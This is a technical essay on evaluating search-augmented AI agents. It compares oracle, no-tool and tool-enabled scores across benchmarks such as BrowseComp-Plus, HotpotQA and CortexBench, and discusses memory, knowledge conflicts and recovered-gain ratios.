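| If the evidence is missing, the system searched properly and didn't find it | Tool failures; unfinished runs |
| A better search engine would find it | Poor queries; stopping too early |

Tool-format penalty is the accuracy a model loses by having to use the tool-calling format, separate from any effect of what the tools return. An unfinished run is one that ends without a scorable answer because of a crash, timeout, rate limit or exhausted budget.

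A little algebra shows how much depends on the second and third premises. Let $p$ be the share of tool-enabled runs that find all the evidence, $u$ the accuracy of those runs and $g$ the accuracy of the rest. Then

$$\mu_{\text{tool}} = p\,u + (1-p)\,g.$$

Under the bottleneck argument, $u$ equals the oracle score and $g$ is zero. With an oracle score of 90% and a tool-enabled score of 65%, $p = 0.65/0.90$, so the system finds the evidence 72% of the time. If it also answers 40% of questions correctly when it doesn't find the evidence, $p$ falls to 50%. If instead $g$ is zero but clutter and the tool format reduce $u$ to 70%, $p$ is 93%. Perfect search would then raise the score by 5 points, to 70%, which is still 20 points below the oracle score.

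Measurements on MPW-Bench contradict the third premise, even though no model can have memorised the answers. GPT-5 scored 33.2% with search but found only 19.2% of the facts on average. The share of questions on which it found every fact can't exceed that average, so at least 14 of its 33 points came from questions where its evidence was incomplete. Gemini 3 Pro scored 18.4% and found 6.4% of the facts, so at least 12 of its points came from such questions. The models probably got these points by guessing or reasoning from partial evidence, since many of the benchmark's questions ask for a choice between two named things.

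The third premise seems to hold better on BrowseComp-Plus. On 366 questions, some of the six agents in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* retrieved a document containing the answer and others didn't. Those that did answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. But this doesn't rule out memory, because a model that partly remembers an answer can search for it by name and find the document. Memory then raises $p$ instead of $g$. This is a serious possibility, because MiniMax M2.5 answered many BrowseComp questions without tools in the *LiveBrowseComp* runs.

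The second premise also requires the same model in both settings. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* used GPT-4o as the reader in its oracle runs, and GPT-4o scored 87.5%. The six agents scored between 13.4 and 49.5 points lower. As the paper acknowledges, this gap reflects both imperfect retrieval and the difference between the two readers, so it doesn't measure how much the agents would gain from better retrieval.

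A tool failure in the same study bears on the fourth premise. Tongyi DeepResearch sent its queries as lists, but the harness accepted only single strings, so about one in nine of its intended searches never reached the retriever. Any evidence lost this way would look like a weakness in search, although correcting the format would recover it.

The last premise depends on what "retrieval" means, since it can cover both the search engine and the model's use of it. Chen, Ma and colleagues took GPT-4.1's oracle score as a sign of how much a perfect retriever could achieve. Qwen3-32B also did well in the oracle setting, but it scored only 10.4% with the embedding retriever, against 35.4% for GPT-4.1. Because Qwen3-32B made fewer than one search per question, they attributed its low score to a weak ability to combine reasoning with searching. Both models failed to find evidence, but a better search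 engine can do little for a model that rarely searches. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* supports the same distinction. All six agents used the same retriever, but the average share of answer-bearing documents retrieved ranged from 52.0% to 78.7%, a difference that must come from how the agents searched.

### Two systems with the same three scores

Memory can hide a large difference in search ability even when all the other premises hold. Suppose two systems know the answers to the same 40 of 100 questions. Each answers 40 correctly with no tools, 65 with tools and 90 with the gold evidence.

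System A relies entirely on search, so it is right exactly when its search finds the evidence. This happens for 65% of the questions it can answer from memory and 65% of those it can't. With tools, System B still correctly answers all 40 questions it can answer from memory, and its search finds evidence for 25 of the other 60.

| Tool-enabled results | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 40 known questions | 26 | 40 |
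| Right answers on the 60 unknown questions | 39 | 25 |
| Total score | 65 | 65 |
| Search success on unknown questions | 65% | 42% |

On a new test of questions that neither system has seen, with search working as before, A would score about 65% and B about 42%. The original scores don't show this difference, because tools add 25 points to both systems and leave both 25 points below their oracle scores.

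The two gaps also need different fixes. Suppose the ten questions each system misses in the oracle setting are all questions it can't answer from memory and for which its search finds nothing. System A then gets 14 questions wrong that it could have answered from memory. If it fell back on memory whenever a search failed, it would score 79 without better search, and only 11 points of its gap would remain. System B already uses its memory, so it needs better search to close all 25 points of its gap.

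Evidence coverage, the share of questions for which a system finds the evidence, distinguishes A from B if it is measured on the 60 questions that the systems missed without tools. On those questions, A's coverage is 65% and B's is 42%. Coverage on all 100 questions can hide the difference. A finds the evidence for 65 of them, and B finds it for 25 if it doesn't search for the 40 answers it remembers. But if B looked up all 40 and found support for every one, its coverage would also be 65%. Question-by-question results would show A losing 14 answers that it had right without tools, although random variation also produces such reversals. Restricting the comparison to runs that called a tool would introduce a selection problem.

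Chen, Ma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 on BrowseComp-Plus with the same retriever. Opus 4 scored 36.1% and GPT-4.1 scored 35.4%, although Opus 4 had retrieved 50.8% of the evidence documents and GPT-4.1 only 36.9%. Either Opus 4 used the evidence it found less effectively, or GPT-4.1 answered more questions correctly from memory or by guessing. No-tool runs on the same questions would help decide between these explanations.

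In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, the newer models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came even closer, at 69.2% and 68.6%. In most of its errors, DeepSeek had retrieved no document containing the answer. Kimi had retrieved at least one such document in 52.0% of its errors, and in 71.4% of those cases it had retrieved every such document.

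## Oracle against no-tool: what supplied evidence adds

The difference between oracle and no-tool scores estimates the total effect of putting the gold evidence in the prompt, since neither setting involves searching. Longer prompts and different instructions may account for a little of the difference, but most of it should come from the evidence.

The difference between oracle and no-tool accuracy equals the share of questions that change from wrong to right, minus the share that change from right to wrong. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 answered 37 of 74 HotpotQA questions correctly without evidence and 62 with the gold documents, a gain of 34 points. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that software retrieves passages and adds them to the prompt.) These totals are consistent with GPT-5 keeping all 37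 right answers and correcting 25 of the 37 wrong ones (68%), but also with it losing five right answers and correcting 30 wrong ones (81%).

The difference also shrinks when a model can answer more questions from memory. On 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of multi-document questions, GPT-5 scored 82.9% with the gold documents, almost the same as on HotpotQA, but 62.9% without them, a gain of only 20 points. Some benchmarks leave even less room for a gain. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Qwen3-32B correctly answered 84.6% of questions from memory on CounterFact, a benchmark for studying false passages, so evidence could add at most 15 points. On SQuAD it answered 32.4% from memory, so evidence could add up to 68 points.

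When a model answers a question correctly in both the oracle and no-tool settings, the scores don't show whether it read the answer in the oracle run or remembered it. To find out, researchers need cases where reading and remembering lead to different answers.

### When memory and evidence disagree

Such cases are called knowledge conflicts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds: the supplied text can contradict the model's memory, two supplied passages can contradict each other, and the model's memory can be inconsistent, so that the model's answer changes when the question is reworded. The first kind can show whether a model uses the supplied text.

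In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. Just before each question, the prompt stated a wrong answer in one confident sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time, although GPT-5.5 had answered 62.0% of the questions correctly without the sentence. Llama 4 Maverick followed the sentence less often, on 72.0% of questions about the best-known subjects.

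How often the models followed the sentence depended heavily on the prompt's instructions. In a test on 100 of the questions, all five models followed it essentially every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 7.6% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. Evaluators should publish the exact wording of their oracle prompt because it affects how much of the score comes from memory.

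Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found more interference from memory in *Task Matters*. They chose questions on which a model held a consistent belief, then gave it passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party. When the prompt told the model to answer from the passage alone, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. The passages also interfered with the model's recall. When the prompt asked for the model's own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage and 33.7% with a plausible contradiction.

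Differences between the tasks can explain why the two studies seem to conflict. Jeripity Venkata's models only had to copy a name from the preceding sentence, and Sun and colleagues also found little effect when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage. The 31-point loss occurred on questions that required some interpretation, as most multi-document questions do. In an ordinary oracle run, the evidence is true and often matches the model's memory, so memory probably contributes to the score.

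Some researchers have looked inside models for attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) that favour either memory or context. *Memory vs. Context?* cites Li and colleagues (2025), who found that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between memory and context changes slightly. The heads are therefore an unreliable guide to whether an individual answer came from memory or context.

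### Altered evidence and invented facts

Evaluators can alter the gold evidence and check whether the answer changes with it. *Search From the Start* (2026) gives the example of a passage that puts Albert Einstein's birth in 1889 instead of 1879. It measures the model's preference as

$$\log P(\text{original}) - \log P(\text{altered}),$$

where each $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. If a model gives 1879 a probability of 0.80 and 1889 a probability of 0.02, the value is 3.7. If the altered passage changes these to 0.50 and 0.30, it falls to 0.5. The model still prefers 1879, but the fall shows that the passage has affected it.

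*Search From the Start* also trained a model to rely on retrieved text. That model was worse than the comparison model at answering from memory, but better at giving the answer that the supplied evidence supported. Both differences widen the gap between oracle and no-tool scores, but only the second reflects better use of evidence.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) uses a stricter test in its study of storing documents in added model weights. It gives one fact a different made-up value in each of two copies of a passage, then asks the same question about both. A model that gives the right value for each copy must have used the document, because its original weights contain neither value. The same test would work with passages in a prompt.

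Altered passages have drawbacks. A model loses points for rejecting a false passage, even though rejecting it may be sensible. Jeripity Venkata argues from two older studies that the method of alteration also matters. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names inside existing passages, and models kept their remembered answers about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models accepted about 96% of them. After a name is swapped, other details in the passage can still fit the original person. Grading is also a problem because the expected answer is false in the real world. Sun and colleagues switched to multiple-choice questions after finding that their judge model graded some answers wrongly because of its prior knowledge.

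Invented facts avoid most of this conflict because the model has no memorized facts for them to contradict. *SynthWorlds* (2025) builds two matching collections of documents, one about real people and places and one about invented ones, with equivalent tasks for each. The difference between a model's scores on the two collections estimates how much its knowledge of the real world helps.

Liu and colleagues turned existing questions into invented ones by replacing the names in the question, answer and documents while keeping the chain of reasoning. They then asked a model each new question three times without evidence and discarded any question it answered correctly even once. The effect on HotpotQA was large.

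| Model | Original, no evidence | Original, gold evidence | Renamed, no evidence | Renamed, gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.0% | 83.8% | 1.4% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9% | 93.2% | 13.5% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1% | 81.1% | 4.1% | 51.4% |

On the renamed questions, GPT-5's gain from evidence rose from 34 to 42 points, but its score with gold evidence fell by 41 points. Memory may have contributed that much to the original oracle score. The drop could also have come from the rejection step, which removes easily guessed questions, or from automatic renaming, which can make documents inconsistent. Claude answered 73.0% of the renamed questions, so unanswerable questions can't be the main reason for GPT-5's low score.

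Asking a model to invent questions from scratch worked less well. One invented question was about the lead guitarist of a band called The Echoes. The generated document gave the name as Alex Chen, but there is a real band called The Echoes, and the tested model answered with that band's guitarist, Vic Briggs.

Evaluators can also keep the original questions and report the oracle score separately for those the model failed without evidence. This would show whether GPT-5 scored 68%, 81% or something else on its 37 failures. A single no-tool attempt isn't enough to identify such failures. Suppose a model can answer 40 of 100 questions from memory half the time and can never answer the other 60. One attempt would leave about 80 failures, including 20 on questions the model sometimes remembers. Counting only questions it failed three times would leave about 65, including five it sometimes remembers.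 The failed questions are harder than the full set, so evaluators should also report the score on the remaining questions, where evidence can only maintain or lower a perfect score.

### The fraction of the gain recovered

The oracle and no-tool scores can also serve as the two ends of a scale for other settings. Xia proposes a protocol with four conditions, all without tools. The model receives the question with no evidence, with the full collection of passages, with a few passages that software has retrieved, or with only the gold evidence. The model, questions, answer format and scoring stay the same. For a condition $c$, such as full context or retrieved passages, the recovered fraction is

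$$R_c = \frac{S_c - S_{\text{no}}}{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{no}}},$$

where each $S$ is a score. The numerator is how much condition $c$ improves on having no evidence, and the denominator is how much the gold evidence does. A value of 1 means that the condition gains as much as the oracle, and 0 means that it gains nothing.

Suppose the oracle score is 0.90 and a system scores 0.60 with retrieved passages. If it scores 0.10 without evidence, it has recovered

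$$\frac{0.60 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = \frac{0.50}{0.80} = 62.5\%$$

of the possible gain. If it scores 0.50 without evidence, it has recovered

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.50}{0.90 - 0.50} = \frac{0.10}{0.40} = 25\%.$$

The distance to the oracle is 30 points in both cases, so leaving out the no-evidence score would hide the difference. Leaving out the oracle score can also hide a difference. Two systems might each gain 30 points from retrieved passages, but if gold evidence would add 40 points for one and 80 for the other, the first has recovered 75% of its possible gain and the second 37.5%.

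The ratio is valid only if $S_{\text{oracle}} > S_{\text{no}}$. Xia divided the questions into groups by type and other features, and found that 10 of Qwen3-14B's 38 HotpotQA groups failed this condition. On the questions in those groups, the model's F1 was 0.742 without evidence, 0.825 with retrieved passages and 0.703 with the gold evidence. The ratio for the retrieved passages would be −213%, although they produced the highest score of the three. All 10 groups contained comparison questions, which often name the possible answers and so are easier to guess.

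Even when the condition holds, a small denominator makes the ratio unstable. If the no-evidence score is 0.50 and the oracle score is 0.52, a change of 0.01 in $S_c$ changes the recovered fraction by 50 percentage points.

Ratios can also fall below 0 or above 1. Xia's summary figures replace negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1, while the released data keep the raw ratios. This clipping makes averages easier to read but can bias them. If two groups have raw ratios of 0.8 and 1.2, their average is 1.0 before clipping and 0.9 after.

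### Full context against retrieved passages

Xia tested five open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-Small3.1-24B. Each model answered 200 synthetic questions, 200 from HotpotQA and 500 from 2WikiMultihopQA under all four conditions, for a total of 18,000 predictions. For the retrieved condition, software selected three short passages by matching their words to those in the question. The table shows results for two of the models, with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

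| Model and questions | No evidence | Full context | Retrieved | Oracle | Recovered, full context | Recovered, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, synthetic | 0.8 | 52.6 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 53.5% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 30.1 | 68.9 | 55.8 | 79.5 | 78.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 27.4 | 56.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 | 53.4% | 36.7% |
| Mistral-Small3.1-24B, synthetic | 2.2 | 62.1 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 62.5% | 99.6% |
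| Mistral-Small3.1-24B, HotpotQA | 35.2 | 74.4 | 59.2 | 83.0 | 80.9% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-Small3.1-24B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 27.8 | 62.5 | 40.9 | 79.9 | 59.6% | 30.8% |

All five models scored higher with retrieved passages on the synthetic questions and with full context on the other two sets. The synthetic prompts were long, which makes evidence harder to use, and the retriever removed most of the irrelevant text. On HotpotQA, the retriever often removed necessary text too, and its three chunks contained the complete chain of evidence for only 54% of questions. Sixteen chunks from an embedding retriever raised Qwen3-14B's HotpotQA score to 62.2, still below the roughly 69 it scored with full context.

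These results apply to small models and simple retrievers that search once, and the full HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA contexts were short enough for the models to read. They therefore don't show that full context is generally better than retrieval for multi-document questions.

The recovered fractions also depend on how Xia averaged them. Xia calculated a clipped ratio for each valid group and gave every group equal weight. For Gemma3-12B with full context on 2WikiMultihopQA, this gives 36.9%. Putting its overall scores of 31.4, 53.7 and 78.3 into the formula instead gives 47.5%. The 200 synthetic questions form 134 groups, so at least 68 groups have only one question. The F1 scores are a safer basis for comparing full context with retrieval, and they favour the same condition in each row of the table.

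Xia also tried to use automatic rules to label the causes of individual errors, such as failing to locate the evidence or failing to combine it. On a sample of 300 errors, these labels matched the final human labels only 51% of the time. The protocol is therefore better at comparing conditions than at explaining a particular wrong answer.

### Why other settings can beat the oracle

Xia calls the oracle score a reference rather than the best a model could achieve with perfect search, because annotated evidence can omit neighbouring sentences, alternative names and other passages that support the same answer. The unmarked article on Andrew Wood in the Malfunkshun example is one such passage.

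In Xia's results on the synthetic questions, the older model Qwen2.5-14B scored higher with retrieved passages (97.5) than with gold evidence (90.3). The group averages give a raw ratio of 1.079, which clipping reduces to 1. Retrieved chunks can include text next to the gold passage, which may have helped.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with HippoRAG, a retrieval system that organises documents as a graph of linked facts. On 70 original 2WikiMultihopQA questions, GPT-5 answered 63 correctly with HippoRAG's passages and 58 with the gold documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered two more questions correctly with HippoRAG than with the gold documents. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that the gold documents set an upper limit on accuracy.

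The choice of gold evidence also affects every recovered fraction. If a system scores 0.10 with no evidence, 0.60 with retrieved evidence and 0.90 with oracle evidence, retrieval recovers 62.5% of the oracle gain. If less complete annotations reduced the oracle score to 0.80, the same system would appear to recover 71%.

### Recovered gains on CortexBench

*CORTEX* introduces CortexBench, a benchmark with the scores needed to apply the ratio to recent models with search. Its 917 questions come from Chinese web documents. The 320 bridge questions require a model to connect facts from two documents, and the 597 comparison questions require it to contrast them. Each question has its own pool of 6,000 documents. In the one-search setting, the model writes one query and receives up to five chunks of text. In the multi-search setting, it can search up to three times.

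The table gives accuracy on bridge questions for the seven models released since the start of 2025. The recovered fractions are calculated from the overall scores.

| Model | No-tool | One search | Multi-search | Oracle | Recovered, one search | Recovered, multi-search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47.2% | 58.4% | 60.9% | 96.1% | 23% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.3% | 50.9% | 62.5% | 91.9% | 28% | 48% |
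| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.7% | 52.5% | 59.1% | 84.0% | 36% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.9% | 38.1% | 63.0% | 80.1% | 15% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1% | 65.7% | 52.5% | 82.5% | 69% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30.9% | 44.0% | 54.1% | 90.2% | 22% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.3% | 41.3% | 52.2% | 94.8% | 17% | 34% |

Gold evidence raises GPT-5.4's score by 48.9 points, from 47.2% to 96.1%. One search recovers 11.2 of those points, and multi-search recovers 13.7. GPT-5.4 has the third-highest multi-search score but the lowest recovered fraction, because it already answered so many questions correctly without evidence. Its retrieval results support this explanation. In the multi-search runs, it retrieved at least one of the two gold documents for only 28.6% of bridge questions, so at least 32 of its 60.9 points came from questions where it retrieved neither.

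However, the recovered fraction shouldn't replace accuracy for ranking models. Xia intends it for comparing conditions within one model, and a low oracle score raises it. Gemini 3 Pro recovered 65% partly because it scored only 80.1% with gold evidence. If its oracle score had matched GPT-5.4's, the same search results would have given a recovered fraction of 49%. Gemini 3 Pro still found more evidence, retrieving at least one gold document for 55.0% of bridge questions.

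GPT-5.4 also wrote the questions and judged the answers. This could have inflated its no-tool score, which would make its recovered fraction too low. GPT-5.4 doesn't seem to have had an unusual advantage in the oracle setting, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher there on comparison questions, 95.7% to 94.5%.

On those comparison questions, GPT-5.4 scored 32.3% without tools, 48.4% with one search and 51.6% with multi-search, so the searches recovered 26% and 31% of the gain from supplied evidence. That gain was 62 points, compared with 49 on bridge questions. It was larger because GPT-5.4 answered fewer comparison questions correctly without tools, not because it used the evidence better; its oracle score was slightly lower on them. Questions from time-sensitive documents show the same effect. GPT-5.4 answered 32.7% of them correctly without tools, compared with 40.8% of those from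 documents whose content doesn't date, but its oracle scores were 94.9% and 95.2% respectively.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only model in the table whose bridge score fell when it could search more than once, from 65.7% to 52.5%. *CORTEX* suggests that its later queries found no further evidence and may have added distracting text. This can't be the whole explanation, because the share of bridge questions for which it retrieved a gold document also fell, from 38.4% to 14.1%. The multi-search figure counts documents from every round, so extra searches could not have lowered it. Either the model's first search was worse in the multi-search runs, or the retrieval figures contain an error.

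## Tool-enabled against no-tool: what tool access adds

Subtracting a model's no-tool score from its tool-enabled score gives the net effect of tool access. This helps someone decide whether search is worth paying for, but it doesn't measure how well the model searches. A search may only confirm an answer the model already remembered, which leaves the score unchanged. It may also lead the model to abandon a correct answer, or to open a web page that contains the benchmark's answers.

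### Gains by task and by model

In *TIDE-Bench*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems with and without tools on 500 questions from each of six datasets. Models mostly used search for the factual questions and Python code for the mathematics. The table shows how many percentage points the tools added.

| Dataset | Average of eight systems | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
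| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | +25.9 | +35.2 | +9.6 | −5.8 |
| HotpotQA (multi-document questions) | +4.1 | +10.2 | −6.4 | −9.2 |
| SQuAD v2 (some questions have no answer) | −7.4 | −5.4 | +2.4 | +1.4 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | −3.3 | −2.8 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| MATH (competition maths) | −2.4 | −1.8 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad maths) | −0.6 | +5.0 | +0.8 | −8.4 |

Search helped most on SimpleQA, where one fact from the web often settles the question. It helped less on HotpotQA because, according to Li and colleagues, the model still has to combine the evidence it finds. The average score fell on SQuAD v2, and they suggest that extra passages made it harder for models to recognise questions with no answer. However, more than half of that average loss came from SearchR1, an open model trained to search, which fell from 54.6% to 22.0%. In mathematics, code helps only if the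 model first turns the problem into a correct calculation.

The SimpleQA results show why the gain from tools isn't a measure of search skill. GPT-5.4 fell from 46.2% without tools to 40.4% with them, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 3.8% to 39.0%. The two models scored about the same with tools, but their changes differ by 41 points, mainly because Qwen3-4B's score without tools was so low. GPT-5.4's loss is harder to explain. Searching may have led it to replace correct answers with wrong ones, and the tool-call format itself may account for some of the loss.

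### What the no-tool run looks like

The gain also depends on how well the evaluator sets up the no-tool run. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) compared no-tool prompts with several ways of prompting models to use search or a calculator. A no-tool prompt had the best average score in 10 of the 16 combinations of four models and four datasets. The models learned the tool format from a few examples in the prompt, so their results are a poor guide to current agents, which developers train to use tools.

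In earlier work, researchers often built the no-tool baseline by keeping the tool-calling format and having the model write the tool's output itself. Jacovi and colleagues found that ordinary step-by-step reasoning beat this baseline about as often as it lost to it. They recommend testing several no-tool prompts, because an evaluator who runs only the weaker baseline will overstate what tools add.

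GroundEval, Flynt's test of agents that answer questions about a simulated company's records, had a no-tool baseline that was hard to beat. Flynt calls the no-tool score a floor and writes that any gap between it and the tool-enabled score is "attributable to corpus and tool access", not to quirks in how the questions are worded. These are DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

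| Type of question | Questions | No-tool | Tool-enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this employee have known this fact by this date? | 30 | 0.200 | 0.214 |
| Would this event have happened without that earlier one? | 27 | 0.220 | 0.063 |
| Did an expected event happen? | 39 | 0.487 | 0.359 |

Tools lowered the score on two of the three question types. Over all 96 questions, the average fell from about 0.32 without tools to 0.23 with them, although the no-tool score was supposed to be a lower bound.

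Flynt's claim is right in one respect. Both settings used the same questions, so differences in question wording can't have caused the gap. The gap is the total effect of giving the model tools and records, including the overhead.

But the wording can still contribute to the gap. Flynt reports that the no-tool model earned many of its points on the first two types by exploiting regularities in the phrasing. If search results led the model to stop relying on those cues, it would lose those points. In one run, the agent had to decide whether an incident had led to a later message from outside the company. It opened the right incident ticket but ignored a linked discussion that connected the two events. It then searched for "contact summary", found nothing and answered that there was no causal link. A model with only the question might have guessed correctly that the incident led to the message.

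The samples are also small. The loss on questions about whether an expected event happened amounts to five answers out of 39, which could be chance. The loss on questions about earlier events is proportionally larger, but comes from only 27 questions and one model.

### Corrections and induced errors

Tool access can correct many answers and make many others wrong, leaving a net gain near zero. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, looked for both effects in DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that answer questions about images. Both agents can write Python code to crop or enlarge part of an image or to do a calculation. The researchers ran each agent on 15 benchmarks, once with its tools on and once with a prompt that forbade code.

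They sorted the questions on which an agent had called a tool into four classes, depending on whether it was right in each setting.

| Class | Without tools | With tools | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved success | Right | Right | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Unrepaired failure | Wrong | Wrong | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Effective correction | Wrong | Right | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Induced error | Right | Wrong | 9.4% | 4.0% |

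The net value of tools is the share of effective corrections minus the share of induced errors. For DeepEyesV2 this is −0.1 points, even though the outcome changed on almost a fifth of the questions. For Thyme it is +0.5 points.

Guo and colleagues also used a model to judge what each tool call had contributed. On questions about reading text in images, 63.6% of DeepEyesV2's calls only confirmed a conclusion it had already reached. One agent, asked what a glove in a photograph was made of, wrote code that only displayed the original image again. With code forbidden, DeepEyesV2 still correctly answered 59.7% of the questions for which the judge found that a tool had supplied new, correct information that the agent used.

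The paper's main result is that 93.2% of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those Thyme solved with tools, were also solved in at least one of two no-tool settings. One setting was the same agent with code forbidden, and the other was the Pure-Text Reasoner, a separate model that Guo and colleagues trained on DeepEyesV2's source data with the tool calls removed. The overlap is larger because a success in either setting counts; the same agent with code forbidden solved about 85% of the problems DeepEyesV2 had solved with tools and 91% of those Thyme had.

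Thyme's figure is weak evidence about tools because Thyme rarely used them. It called a tool on only about 800 questions and answered about 17,000 correctly, so at least 95% of its right answers involved no tool call. DeepEyesV2 called tools on almost every question, which makes its overlap more informative. That overlap varied by benchmark. On MathVision, a set of visual maths problems, 25.7% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools went unsolved in both no-tool settings. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, the share was only 0.7%.

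### Which part of a tool call matters

Guo and colleagues edited finished tool-enabled trajectories and had the model answer again, to separate the act of calling a tool from what the tool returned. The format-only edit kept the agent's code but replaced the result with an empty placeholder. The result-only edit kept the result and deleted the code.

For DeepEyesV2, the code mattered more than the result. On chart questions, the format-only runs agreed with the original runs on whether an answer was right 90.8% of the time, compared with 85.8% for result-only runs and 83.3% for runs with code forbidden. On the ChartQA benchmark, the agent scored 88.1% with the full trajectory, 87.1% with only the code and 80.2% with only the result. Writing code may help the model work through a problem even if the code is never run. Alternatively, the model may handle an isolated result poorly because results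 always followed code in its training.

For Thyme, the result-only runs came slightly closer to the original outcomes. Outcomes on reasoning questions still changed 10.4% of the time, even though Thyme had called a tool on fewer than 2% of those questions. Most of these changes must be ordinary variation between runs, because those trajectories contained no tool call to edit. The same variation probably accounts for some of DeepEyesV2's effective corrections and induced errors.

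### Forbidding tools to a model trained on them

A model trained to use tools may perform unusually badly when a prompt forbids them. Its no-tool score then underestimates what it could do without tools, and the gain from tools looks too large. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their no-code prompt puts the agents in conditions unlike those they were trained in. But this mismatch would have increased the gain and reduced the overlap, so it can't explain why they found little gain and a large overlap.

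It could explain some of the losses on individual benchmarks. On TreeBench, which tests detailed visual reasoning, DeepEyesV2 fell from 41.5% to 33.1% when the prompt forbade code. The Pure-Text Reasoner, a model of the same size, scored 42.2% without tools, so the drop doesn't show that a model of that size needs tools to do well on TreeBench. The Pure-Text Reasoner isn't an exact control, because a different model rewrote its training examples and the final stage of its training used only 30,000 of DeepEyesV2's 82,000 examples.

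No-tool runs can also differ in how much the model reasons. In *LiveBrowseComp*, DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 49.4 points from tools on BrowseComp, compared with 28.5 for MiniMax M2.5. But DeepSeek's no-tool runs were done without extended reasoning, while other models, such as Kimi K2.6, could reason at length. Some of DeepSeek's larger gain may come from this difference, so the two figures aren't a fair comparison of what search adds.

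### How much agents know before searching

*LiveBrowseComp* examines whether search agents discover answers or mainly check answers they already suspect. Its first experiment tested six models without tools on four benchmarks: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, the general-assistant test GAIA, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which consists of expert-level academic questions. Across the 24 model-benchmark pairs, pass@4 averaged 38.9% and ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%, the highest score being Kimi K2.6's on BrowseComp-ZH.

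These figures allow four attempts per question and come from a prompt that encourages guessing, so they are higher than a single cautious attempt would give. But many BrowseComp answers are specific names, so luck is an unlikely explanation for scores of 20% to 44%. A no-tool run can't distinguish a model that learned the underlying facts from one that saw the benchmark's questions and answers in training. *LiveBrowseComp* argues that broad knowledge can produce such scores even without leaked questions.

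To see how agents searched, the researchers traced where each query on BrowseComp-Plus came from. They called a query model-originated if its key information first appeared in the model's reasoning, and retrieval-originated if it first appeared in a search result. For all four models shown, more than half of the queries were model-originated, and the share rose above 60% later in the search.

The high share of model-originated queries shows that models generate many of their own leads, but not that they already know the answer, so it is weaker evidence of reliance on memory than it may seem. Someone looking for an unnamed university would also think of candidates and search for each one without knowing which is right. When a model does this, its queries count as model-originated.

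Agents used less than a third of the supporting evidence they retrieved, counting evidence as used if it appeared in the reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rates were 32.2% for DeepSeek V3.2, 31.5% for Kimi K2.5, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7% for GLM-5.1. Some of the unused evidence may have repeated what the agent already knew, and an agent could return to a document after more than three rounds, so these figures don't mean that agents wasted two thirds of the useful documents they found. The trajectories do include cases of agents overlooking evidence.

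### Searching without the evidence

The evidence-blocked experiment also used BrowseComp-Plus. It removed the supporting documents from the search index, leaving only irrelevant documents and hard negatives, which look relevant but don't help. The table gives pass@4.

| Model | No-tool | Evidence-blocked | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | −36.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | −23.2 |
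| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | −13.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | −15.5 |
| GLM-5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | −13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | −16.9 |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% | −19.9 |

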